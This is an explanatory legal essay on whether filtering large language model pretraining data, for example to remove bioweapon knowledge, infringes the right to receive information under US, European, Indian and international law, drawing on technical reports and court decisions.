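# Does filtering AI pretraining data infringe the constitutional right to receive information?

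## How pretraining data is filtered and which constitutional rights are in question

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of its knowledge from a very large body of text called its pretraining data, or corpus. The developer then trains it to follow instructions. Before pretraining begins, developers filter the corpus, using rules or automatic classifiers to leave documents out. They have long filtered out spam and duplicates, and some now also leave out text on subjects such as biological weapons to keep the model from learning it. Courts in the United States, Europe and India accept that freedom of expression protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. This raises the question of whether filtering can infringe a right to receive information, which no court appears to have decided as of early December 2026.

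### From the web to a corpus

A pretraining corpus usually starts with a crawl, an automatic download of billions of web pages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an American open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), gives unusually full counts of how much text remains after each later step. The company began with 245 billion pages. It extracted the text of each page, computed a short fingerprint of that text and dropped every page whose fingerprint had already appeared, which left 97 billion documents. It processed non-English pages separately. For the rest, removing near-copies cut 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 53 trillion. Simple rules on features such as document length reduced that to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score quality reduced it to 9.7 trillion.

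These filtering steps removed more than nine tenths of the text, and none of them was designed to remove dangerous material. Anyone who objects to all filtering is therefore also objecting to the removal of duplicates and junk. A serious complaint has to identify documents that a developer removed because of the information or ideas in them.

That line is blurry, because a rule about form can remove most of the text on a subject. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set of quality rules would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the text in its curated web collections on mathematics, code and science, because technical pages do not look like ordinary prose. It also tested its quality classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects, which such classifiers are known to misjudge.

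### Filtering for hazard

Developers use the same tools to filter out text on a particular topic when they want to keep a model from learning something dangerous. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) sorts the filtering methods found in 55 technical reports on language models into eight kinds, including word lists, blacklists of web addresses, classifiers for toxic language, and "safety policies" that developers describe in little more than a phrase.

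In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage pipeline to filter out knowledge that could help someone work toward biological weapons. They had a language model pick out characteristic terms from 24,453 biology documents, made a blocklist of them, and searched every document in the corpus for those terms. The pipeline kept about 92 percent of documents without further checks because they contained too few of the terms. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. It scored each document by how likely it was to be hazardous, and the pipeline dropped those that scored above a threshold. Because the word search takes little computation and clears most documents first, the classifier used less than one percent of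 the computation required to train the main model.

Somebody has to pick the threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a group working at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, scored every document for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and ran the filter at several settings. They treated the threshold as a dial between safety and usefulness. (They were reporting an experiment, and did not present it as the recipe for any Claude model on sale.)

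An example with invented numbers shows how the filtering threshold works. A corpus contains one million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a good but imperfect classifier scores each document between 0 and 1.

| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 5,000 |
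| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 40,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 200 more hazardous documents and 4,500 more harmless ones, or between 22 and 23 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Lowering it again to 0.2 removes only 90 more hazardous documents and 35,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 390 for each. At 0.2, almost 98 percent of the documents the filter removes are harmless. The classifier misjudges only 4 percent of harmless documents, but hazardous documents are so rare that these errors far outnumber them. A court deciding whether a filter goes further than it needs to would largely be considering how many more harmless documents it removes for each additional hazardous one.

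O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards over-filtering to miss as little as possible. In the last phase of training, their word list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents. Using a classifier to check the documents the list had caught cleared nearly half of them, which lowered the share removed to 4.96 percent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, which a document-level filter discards whole.

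In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, and think it works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The difficulties they list include cost, filtering errors, damage to the dataset's quality, the internet's many languages, and cultural bias in judgments about content. They also observe that whether a text is harmful depends on context, which a score given to a document in isolation cannot fully capture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes changing pretraining data as a powerful way to control what a model can do, but warns that experiments with such changes are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

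### Refusals and blocks at run time

Filtering is easy to confuse with two other controls that users encounter far more often. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model after pretraining to decline certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model, so a clever prompt may still draw it out, and anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. In run-time blocking, a separate program reads the request or the answer and stops it.

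Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difference. Both are the same model, with identical weights. Fable, the public version, has blocks on risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. The underlying model may therefore well contain the information that Fable withholds. Such blocks can also be revised quickly. After launching the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, then retrained it to let through more benign work. Refusals can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

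Nobody can lift a pretraining filter for one vetted virologist. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares the three controls and calls the effect of pretraining filtering "fundamental" and that of run-time control "superficial". It also rates filtering as the most expensive to use, since a significant change to the data means training again from scratch. Of the three, filtering limits a model's knowledge the most, although a filtered model can still work with a document that a user or a search tool provides.

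### Who reports safety filtering

Most frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) use at least basic data filtering as a safety measure, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. What they publish about it varies a good deal.

OpenAI's statement about its gpt-oss models of August 2025 is the most specific. The company wrote that it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and had reused filters from the older GPT-4o, so the practice is not new. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* reports safety filtering and the removal, case by case, of pornographic content, violent content and material that violates laws on child sexual abuse imagery. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, covers a corpus of more than ten trillion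 text tokens. It lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files, as ways to screen out content that is illegal under EU law. It also mentions "safety filtering" of the rest without naming the subjects. Reflection AI reports that it removed harmful content and personal information from Beam's data. Anthropic's account of the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification but does not specify what the classifiers look for.

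According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, earlier developers sometimes published both the filtered and the unfiltered corpus, while recent reports tend to describe filtering only in very generic terms. This is a practical obstacle for a would-be litigant, because a user who gets a poor answer about toxin chemistry, for example, usually cannot tell whether a filter removed the source material, the model refused, or the model never learned the subject well.

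### Four situations and three kinds of claimant

The same filter can raise quite different legal questions depending on who wanted it.

*Voluntary filtering* is a private developer's own choice, without official demand. OpenAI's biosecurity filter for gpt-oss is the standard example.

In *pressured filtering*, a private developer also filters the data, but does so in response to threats, requests or contract terms from officials. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration pressured American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. That pressure concerned instructions to models, not training data. The equivalent for training data would be an official telling a developer that its government contract depends on leaving out a certain body of research.

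*Mandated filtering* is filtering that a law or binding order requires. The closest example is in China, where rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann, relying on Financial Times reporting, describe Chinese companies that remove "problematic" text and build keyword databases. By their account, the rules govern what a model produces, and filtering the data is one way to comply. In the United States and Europe, the closest parallel is child sexual abuse imagery, which is generally a crime to possess, so developers could hardly keep it in a corpus. A statute that orders developers to remove otherwise lawful papers on how to make viruses more transmissible is a harder hypothetical case.

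*State-run filtering* concerns a model that a public body builds or controls through its funding. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" for training domestic models, and China's internet regulator announced plans in 2024 for a chatbot that follows political guidelines. A milder case would be a national research agency that trains a model for public universities and leaves weapons-related documents out of the training data. In the United States, the agency might argue that the model is government speech, meaning the state's own expression, which the First Amendment does not require to be neutral between viewpoints.

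Users are the obvious claimants, because the right to receive information is theirs if it is anyone's. Authors might also complain, because a toxicologist whose papers a filter drops loses one route to readers. These losses may fall unevenly, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found when they measured whose names filters remove. Developers could challenge a mandate as state interference with their own choice of text, but when they filter voluntarily, they are the ones a user would want to sue.

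### The constitutional texts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution provides that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech ...". It does not mention readers or list any exceptions. Courts have also applied it to the rest of the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to the states.

Article 10(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone "the right to freedom of expression", including freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Article 10(2) attaches "duties and responsibilities" to these freedoms. It permits restrictions that are "prescribed by law", are "necessary in a democratic society" and serve one of the listed interests, which include "national security, territorial integrity or public safety", the prevention of crime and the protection of health.

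Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution gives "all citizens" the right "to freedom of speech and expression". The state may impose "reasonable restrictions" on this right by law under Article 19(2). The permitted grounds are the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to an offence.

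The differences in wording matter for filtering. Only the European text mentions receiving information. The Indian text is the only one limited to citizens, which excludes foreign users and, as Indian courts read it, companies in their own right. Its list of grounds for restriction also omits public safety and health. A law against bioweapon knowledge in training data would fit easily under Article 10(2), but in India it would have to rest on a ground such as the security of the state or public order.

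### The legal tests

The right to receive information is the audience's side of free expression. The US Supreme Court inferred it from the freedom of speech, and India's Supreme Court read a right to know into Article 19(1)(a). The right mainly protects access to what others are willing to communicate, and it does not ordinarily force an unwilling speaker to talk. Filtering is hard to fit into this right because the writer of a web page removed from the training data is willing to communicate but the developer is not, and the page is usually still online for anyone who looks it up. Much of the disagreement is about whether filtering cuts the user off from the writer or only denies the user one model's digest of the writer's work.

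A constitutional claim must also be brought against the right defendant. In the United States, the state action requirement means that a claimant must challenge conduct by the government or conduct legally attributable to it, so a company that filters on its own initiative ordinarily cannot be sued on constitutional grounds. Other systems allow some horizontal effect, which means that a constitutional right applies between private parties. The effect is direct when a court enforces the right against a private person, and indirect when the state has a duty to protect people from what other private parties do. Claims under the European Convention can be brought only against states, so claimants there must rely on indirect effect. India's Supreme Court has allowed direct enforcement against private parties, but how far this extends is disputed.

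Once the state is responsible for the filtering, the outcome depends on the kind of rule and the test courts apply to it. American courts call a rule content-based if it treats speech differently because of its subject or message. A rule against pages on virus enhancement is content-based, if rules about a corpus regulate speech at all, but a rule against repeated pages is not. Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Content-neutral rules face a milder test, under which the interest need only be important and the rule may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. European and Indian courts mostly ask instead whether the restriction is proportionate, meaning that it pursues a permitted aim and goes no further than that aim justifies. Under either approach, a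 state defending the strictest threshold in the worked example would have to explain why it removed 35,000 more harmless documents to catch 90 more hazardous ones, and why blocking answers at run time would not have been enough.

The question is whether leaving documents out of a pretraining corpus because of their content infringes the right of a model's would-be users to receive that content. If it does, the next questions are who is responsible and whether safety can justify the infringement. When a developer filters voluntarily, most of the argument is about whether any constitutional duty exists, whereas when a law requires filtering, the argument, at least in the United States, starts with whether that law affects speech at all. The relevant rulings concern other things, such as library shelves, broadcasting licences and websites, so for now every answer is an argument by analogy.

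## The view that filtering restricts what people may receive

On this view, a rule that keeps documents out of a training corpus restricts what people may learn, and anyone who wanted to learn what was excluded has their own complaint, separate from the developer's. The American version of the argument rests mainly on five Supreme Court decisions from 1943 to 1976. The government lost four of them, and in the one it won, the Court still accepted that listeners had an interest at stake.

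### What the Court decided about readers and listeners

In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Struthers, Ohio, that forbade anyone to knock on a door or ring a bell to hand out leaflets. The Court held that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it". A local court had fined Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, ten dollars for delivering an invitation to a religious meeting this way, and the householder who took it was more irritated than pleased. The ordinance had a sensible purpose, since many people in Struthers worked night shifts in the steel industry and slept by day, and burglars often posed as canvassers. But it put the city's judgment in place of each householder's, when the city could have simply punished callers who ignored a request to stay away.

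Unlike Martin, who was handing out leaflets, the people who challenged the law in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) were readers. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and send the addressee a card for requesting delivery. If he did not return the card within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the item and assumed that he wanted nothing similar. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued instead of returning the card for his copy of the *Peking Review*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him on what it called the narrow ground that he had to ask in writing for his own mail. It added that a schoolteacher or someone with a security clearance might well be afraid to do so.

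The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes *Lamont* as the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's. Justice Brennan's concurrence explains that the addressees were asserting their own right, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had any right to send them propaganda. Brennan conceded that the First Amendment does not specifically guarantee access to publications, but he inferred such a guarantee, reasoning that a marketplace of ideas with sellers and no buyers would be barren.

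In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found while searching his house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. The Court said the right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, was "well established", and held that a state cannot make it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home. Georgia had argued that such films might lead to crime. The Court answered that a state could no more ban possession of them for that reason than ban possession of chemistry books because they might lead to homemade spirits.

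Opponents of a mandate to filter out chemistry or biology would quote that line. The mandate's defenders would cite a footnote in the same opinion, where the Court expressed no view on laws against possessing material that could be used to injure the United States, and suggested that compelling reasons may override the reader's right in such cases. Both remarks are dicta, meaning the Court did not need them to decide the case.

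American professors who claimed a right to receive information lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Stanford and other universities had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist writer, to speak in 1969. The Attorney General refused to waive a statute that excluded advocates of world communism, so Mandel gave his New York talk by transatlantic telephone. The professors sued for the chance to debate him in person. The government made two arguments that are bound to come up again in any case about training data. It said that it had restricted only an action, Mandel's entry into the country, and that the professors still had access to his ideas through his books, tapes and telephone calls.

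The Court did not accept that the rule raised no First Amendment problem just because it concerned physical movement. On the second argument, it replied that face-to-face debate and questioning may have qualities that the substitutes lack, but that other means of access might count if it had to balance the interests. It did not balance them, because Congress has such wide power over immigration that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason from the Attorney General was enough. In *AI + 1A*, a defence of free-speech protection for chatbots published by the American think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls the case "a wash" and leaves it off his list of decisions that uphold the right.

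In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. Within one part of the state, the price of the antibiotic tetracycline ranged from $1.20 to $9.00. A drug retailer and one of its pharmacists had already challenged the ban and lost, but this time consumers sued, including a woman who took prescription drugs every day. The Court held that if pharmacists have a right to advertise, customers have a reciprocal right to receive the advertising and can assert it themselves. The dissent objected that customers could find out the prices in other ways. The majority knew of no general principle that lets a state abridge speech because listeners could seek out the speaker and ask.

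That answer helps a user whose model was not trained on papers that are still on the web. But the biggest obstacle to such a user's claim is a sentence in the same opinion, "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker."

### Output without a speaker

A language model is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that a court may not need to find a speaker to apply these cases. They think developers may have speech rights in what their models produce, but they find the question hard because no human at the company has necessarily written or even seen the text. A court can avoid that question by relying on readers' rights.

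Volokh and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda, corporate speech and advertising in large part for the benefit of the audience. People also have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, they note, even though courts periodically say that the dead have no constitutional rights. If free speech exists to serve self-government and the search for truth, it has to serve those who weigh arguments as well as those who make them. They give the example of a state law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, gender identity or climate change, which would keep users from arguments that might change their minds, regardless of who or what composed them. Karl Mannheim and Jeffery Atik had argued that the right to hear covers only communications generated by humans. Volokh and colleagues disagree because they base the right on a communication's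 value to its listeners, which they think does not depend on its origin.

Proponents of this view also see users as speakers, because people research a subject with a model and then write about it. Federal appeals courts have protected the filming of police officers in public partly because a recording supplies material for later speech. A journalist who uses a model to understand a toxin before writing about it could make the same argument.

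Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reaches a similar conclusion from *Lamont* and the Virginia case. He writes that a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis is doing the kind of independent information-seeking that the First Amendment protects. The courts have been more hesitant. The first judge to face the question, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a model's output is speech, and the case then settled.

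### The bookseller's burden

Even if a court accepts the readers' claim to a model's output, the state could reply that it regulates only what goes into the model and that users may read whatever comes out. Barthold answers this argument with an older case about a bookshop.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for booksellers to stock obscene books, even if they didn't know what the books contained. Eleazer Smith had been sentenced to jail under the ordinance for stocking a book that a court found obscene. Although obscenity has no constitutional protection, the Court reasoned that a bookseller who faces prison for books he has not read will sell only the ones he has inspected, so lawful books will disappear along with the obscene ones. The bookseller's burden "would become the public's burden", and the resulting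 censorship would be "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". Barthold concludes that a state cannot evade the right to receive information by putting pressure on the intermediary that supplies it.

The mechanism fits filtering well, because nobody can read a corpus of ten trillion tokens. A developer that faced heavy penalties for any hazardous document left in its training data would set a very low threshold for removing documents, and would lose a lot of harmless text as a result. Even if the law mentioned only weapons, the developer would also remove ordinary toxicology.

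But *Smith* is a narrow decision. The Court said it was considering only a law that dispensed with every mental element of the crime. It left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further. It also accepted that a state may hold food distributors strictly liable for what they sell, because no constitutional guarantee prevents this. It therefore matters whether judges see a model as more like a bookshop or a product. A statute that listed the classes of document to remove and punished only knowing violations would fall outside the holding. To apply *Smith* to such a statute, a court would have to adopt Barthold's broader reading.

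### From the output to the corpus

Volokh and colleagues write about output. Barthold goes further and says that the state may not dictate "what information goes into, or comes out of, the model". Put together, their arguments give a case against mandated filtering that runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects a model's output for the sake of its readers, whether or not anyone counts as the speaker.
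2. What a model can tell its readers depends on its corpus.
3. A state rule that thins the corpus on some subject therefore thins the output on that subject.
4. Such a rule burdens the readers' right, so the state has to justify it.

The claim about output has good support among scholars, but the analogies behind it are weaker than they first appear. Propaganda ministries and dead authors show that a speaker without rights can produce speech that readers are entitled to receive, but each was still a speaker with something to say. Barthold answers that the Supreme Court has often treated hearing as valuable in itself. Of the opinions he cites for this, only one is a majority opinion, and it calls facts the starting point for much essential speech. The others are a dissent, a plurality opinion and a concurrence. Even so, a court that denied output all protection would have to let a state forbid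 chatbots to criticise the governor, and few judges are likely to want that result. The claim about output is probably the safest step in the legal argument, though it remains open.

Barthold makes the factual claim that a model's output depends on its training corpus, but he does not test it. He writes that a model tends to reproduce the range of viewpoints in its training text, and he cites Chinese systems trained on officially vetted data. That example cannot isolate the effect of the corpus, because China also regulates output. The general claim must be right at the extreme, since a model trained on no text about a subject cannot explain it unless someone supplies a document. The link is weaker in less extreme cases, because the same fact usually appears on many pages and a model can still learn it when some of them are removed.

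Redundancy of that kind weakens a user's complaint that one paper is missing. It does much less to weaken a challenge to a safety mandate, because such a mandate would aim to remove every document on a subject so that no copy of the knowledge survives. If the mandate worked, the model's output would change, so the state could hardly argue that the rule keeps models from learning dangerous things and also that it takes nothing from users. The state could still argue that users lose only the dangerous part, but whether that is true would depend on the filter's accuracy.

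A small burden can be enough to infringe the right, since the law struck down in *Lamont* only required the reader to send back a card. The claim also survives if the information is available elsewhere, at least if the majority opinion in the Virginia case is taken at its word. In both cases, though, the state interfered with a speaker who was trying to reach an audience. When the state orders a document removed from a training corpus, it is less clear who the speaker is.

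### Finding a willing speaker

One possible speaker is the person who wrote the filtered document. A toxicologist who puts a paper on the open web wants people to read it, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1976 that protection covers both a communication's source and its recipients. But the mandate does not restrict the paper itself, which anyone can still open. The Post Office, by contrast, was holding a magazine addressed to Lamont. The toxicologist did not address her paper to chatbot users, and may not know that they would have learned from it through the chatbot.

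The developer is the better candidate for a willing speaker. Under a mandate, it is in the same position as Virginia's pharmacists, ready to supply information that the law forbids it to supply. The parties in that case had stipulated that some pharmacies would advertise their prices if the ban were lifted. A user challenging a filtering mandate would need similar evidence that some developer would otherwise keep the documents, and it may be hard to find. OpenAI's biosecurity filter for gpt-oss, for example, was voluntary. If every developer did the same, a law requiring such filters would deprive users of nothing they would otherwise have had. The Court has also been stricter about which listeners may sue since *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). A university or a small open-weight developer that objected to the filter would make the users' case far stronger.

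When a company filters its data voluntarily, the claim fails the willing-speaker requirement, because none of the five decisions gives a reader the right to make an unwilling speaker speak. So there is no need to decide whether the Constitution binds a private company.

A related but less convincing objection is that those decisions concerned messages that already existed, such as a leaflet or a magazine, whereas a model composes its answer only when somebody asks. Virginia's ban covered advertisements that pharmacists had not yet written. The professors in *Mandel* wanted to hear Mandel's answers to questions they had not yet asked, and the Court took that interest seriously. Such live questioning is closer to what people do with a chatbot than anything else the Court discussed in these cases. But the professors lost, so a litigant can take only a sympathetic passage from the case.

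*Stanley* is the weakest of the five precedents here because the U.S. Supreme Court tied the right to receive information to the privacy of the home and left states with broad power over the distribution of obscene films. Barthold concedes this but replies that people also use chatbots at home. That argument might protect someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, but it has little bearing on what a company puts into a corpus in a data centre. Readers may not need *Stanley*, though, because scientific papers, unlike obscene films, generally have constitutional protection outside the home.

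### A right to be left alone or a right to be supplied

These decisions do not entitle a reader to have a source created or stocked. The students in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) came closest when they challenged the removal of books from school libraries, but only a plurality of the justices endorsed their right to receive ideas. Barthold would not want a broader right. He calls a right to have one's opinions reflected in training data "media socialism", because the state would have to decide what mix of views a model should learn. His argument protects readers only against the government, and it would block orders to add documents as well as orders to remove them.

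Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same interest. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown 2026), a survey for philosophy students, describes the theorist Rubén Marciel's view that citizens have a right to information because democracy suffers when they are badly informed. Marciel allows that this right might require governments not to interfere with those who supply information, but might also require them to intervene, for instance by making private media present different views fairly. Brown observes that the interventionist version could justify rules that force chatbots to answer questions on controversial topics, and also rules that stop them from spreading misinformation. So a government could cite the public's right to information in defence of a filtering mandate, at least if it could show that the removed text would have left people worse informed. That defence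 would fit poorly with a rule against accurate papers on viruses, which are dangerous because they are accurate.

The Supreme Court partly accepted this reasoning in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it relied on the public's right to receive "suitable access" to ideas to uphold a duty on broadcasters to cover public issues fairly. It justified the duty by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Five years later, it refused to let Florida impose a right of reply on newspapers. Barthold regards *Red Lion* as a mistake and leaves it off his list.

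Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors. If that is right, the five decisions come from a period when judges cared more about the audience than they do now. This may not matter much in a challenge to a government mandate to filter, because the developer and its users both want the government to stay out. When a developer filters by choice and a user objects, their interests conflict, and the newer decisions favour the developer.

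### The international standard

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have ratified, expressly protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", whereas American judges had to infer a right to receive information. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Aswad (2026) argues in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that the global standard of free expression covers the output of generative AI, so a government that restricts such output has to satisfy its safeguards.

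The covenant's verb "seek" fits a chatbot user better than the language of *Lamont*, which concerned mail that someone else had already sent. Otherwise the argument has the same gap as the American one. Aswad writes about restrictions on output, so a complaint about training data still has to show that filtering the corpus reduces the information in the model's answers. An American user could not win a lawsuit on this basis anyway. When the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it declared that the substantive articles are not self-executing, which means that American courts do not enforce them unless Congress legislates.

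Aswad also applies the standard to companies. Under global norms of corporate responsibility, businesses should respect human rights, so she argues that providers of general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression in their operations. Unlike the earlier versions of the argument, this one covers filtering that a developer chooses for itself. It gives users grounds to criticize the developer but no right to sue, because the best-known of these norms, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, are not binding law. A company following them should look for the harm its work does to people's rights and reduce it. For a pretraining filter, that would plausibly mean measuring how much harmless text a given threshold discards and checking whether a narrower filter would serve the same purpose.

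Brown cites a 2024 study by Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama that compared companies' moderation policies for generative AI with international standards. It found that the policies went significantly beyond the legitimate interests that justify restricting speech. Those policies are public, and they govern what users may ask for and what a chatbot will produce. A researcher judging a corpus in the same way would need to know what the developer had removed, which is seldom public.

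## The view that choosing training data is the developer's own protected speech

The readers' argument fails when a developer filters by choice, because nobody has a right to hear from an unwilling speaker. On a second view, the developer has a speech right of its own, because compiling a corpus is a kind of editing and the First Amendment protects editors when they decide what to leave out. Voluntary filtering would then be protected speech, and a law that tried to undo it would be more likely to infringe the First Amendment than the filtering itself.

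### Newspapers, parades and news feeds

The argument starts with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida statute let any candidate attacked by a newspaper require the paper to print a reply for free. The statute's supporters argued that a few media empires had gained the power to manipulate public opinion, and the Supreme Court had some sympathy with that concern. It struck the statute down anyway, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job and the state may not take it over. The Court also thought editors might cover politics less if they had to give away space for replies.

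In *Hurley* (1995), the Court applied the same reasoning to a parade. Massachusetts had ordered the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The organisers had let in almost everyone else, including trade unions and religious groups, and the parade had no easily summarised message. The Court unanimously held that the parade didn't need such a message to be protected speech. It was enough that the organisers had left out a message they disliked. A training corpus also includes nearly everything, so *Hurley* probably helps developers more than *Tornillo* does.

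A party that exercises editorial discretion can still lose a First Amendment challenge. In 1994 the Court accepted that cable operators exercise such discretion when they choose channels, but three years later it upheld a rule that made them carry local stations, because the rule was meant to preserve local broadcasting for homes without cable, not to change the mix of views. A host that isn't expressing anything has no editorial right. The Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets. It also let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters, because the schools "are not speaking when they host interviews".

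In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label posts. Texas barred platforms from doing any of this based on a post's viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court rulings on both laws and sent the cases back. It did so because NetChoice, a trade association, had challenged the laws as a whole, and neither appeals court had weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their constitutional ones. All nine justices agreed on this holding.

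The Court's discussion of editing is guidance to the lower courts. The appeals court in the Texas case had said that content moderation is not speech, and Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why this was wrong so that the court would not repeat the error. She wrote that platforms create their own expressive product when they apply their standards to other people's posts. They keep their protection even if they exclude only a few posts and nobody would mistake a user's opinion for theirs. A state may not override their choices to get a better balance of views.

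Six justices backed these general principles, and five backed applying them to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Kagan expressly left the laws' other applications open. Barthold concedes that the ruling did not depend on this part of the opinion, but he points out that a majority wrote it to guide the lower courts. A judge with a case about training data would take the principles seriously but would still have to decide whether a corpus is enough like a feed for them to apply.

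### The corpus as an edited work

Barthold thinks that choosing training data is the developer's own protected speech. He argues that a developer edits its model at every stage, first by selecting the training data and then by setting training objectives and guardrails. Companies don't want their models to explain how to hack a network or build an illegal weapon, and he calls their decision to exclude such material an editorial choice. He also points to the public's reaction in early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google because they took the pictures to reflect its opinions. That episode supports the idea that audiences treat a model's output as the company's expression, but it is poor evidence about training data because Google traced the problem to the way it had tuned the product.

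If Barthold is right, a user cannot force a developer to include anything in its training data. The Constitution does not ordinarily give users a claim against a private company, but his argument would also stop a legislature from creating one. The Florida statute in *Tornillo* created such a claim by giving a private person a right to be included.

Excluded authors would also have trouble suing under ordinary commercial law. JD Supra's *Exploring First Amendment and Editorial Judgment Protections for Large Language Models*, a note by the law firm Benesch, describes a 2017 case in which the marketing company e-ventures sued Google for unfair competition after Google removed its websites from search results. A federal court in Florida ruled that the First Amendment protected Google's choice whatever its motive, as it would protect a publisher's. The firm applies this reasoning to language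 models, but mainly to the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. It mentions training data as a place where unintended problems can arise, which is nearly the opposite of an editorial choice.

The state could not require developers to include or exclude training data without justification. In *Moody*, Kagan objected to government coercing speakers to provide "more of some views or less of others". A mandate to filter out virology papers would therefore need a defence, as would a mandate to restore them. But the opinion rejected only Texas's interest in correcting the mix of views, and said that many other interests might suffice. Preventing biological weapons would at least be a different kind of interest from the one Texas offered.

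### A law requiring "all lawful viewpoints"

Suppose a state orders developers to train on "all lawful viewpoints" and forbids them to leave out a document because of the viewpoint it expresses. The Texas law is a useful guide to how this would work. At the Supreme Court, the state's lawyer said that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only the favourable ones. Applied to a corpus, that distinction gives these results:

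| What the developer leaves out | Would the law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Repeated copies of the same page | Yes |
| All papers on making viruses more transmissible | Yes, because the filter targets a subject |
| A terrorist group's propaganda, but not criticism of the group | No |
| Articles against vaccination, but not articles for it | No |

The law would not affect the best-known safety filters, such as those for hazardous biology, because they remove a subject rather than an opinion about it. It would mainly affect filters for extremism and misinformation. If 1,000 of a corpus's 10,000 documents about a terrorist group were propaganda, a developer that wanted to remove the propaganda would have to keep or remove all 10,000. A cautious company might remove them all, and its users would lose 9,000 news reports and histories that nobody had objected to. The Supreme Court feared something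 similar in *Tornillo*.

If choosing training data is expressive, the law would almost certainly fail. Its purpose is to change the balance of views, and the majority in *Moody* said that this interest fails even the milder test for speech regulation. The state could try to defend the law as the cable rule was defended, by claiming a purpose unrelated to content, but a law about viewpoints is unlikely to have one.

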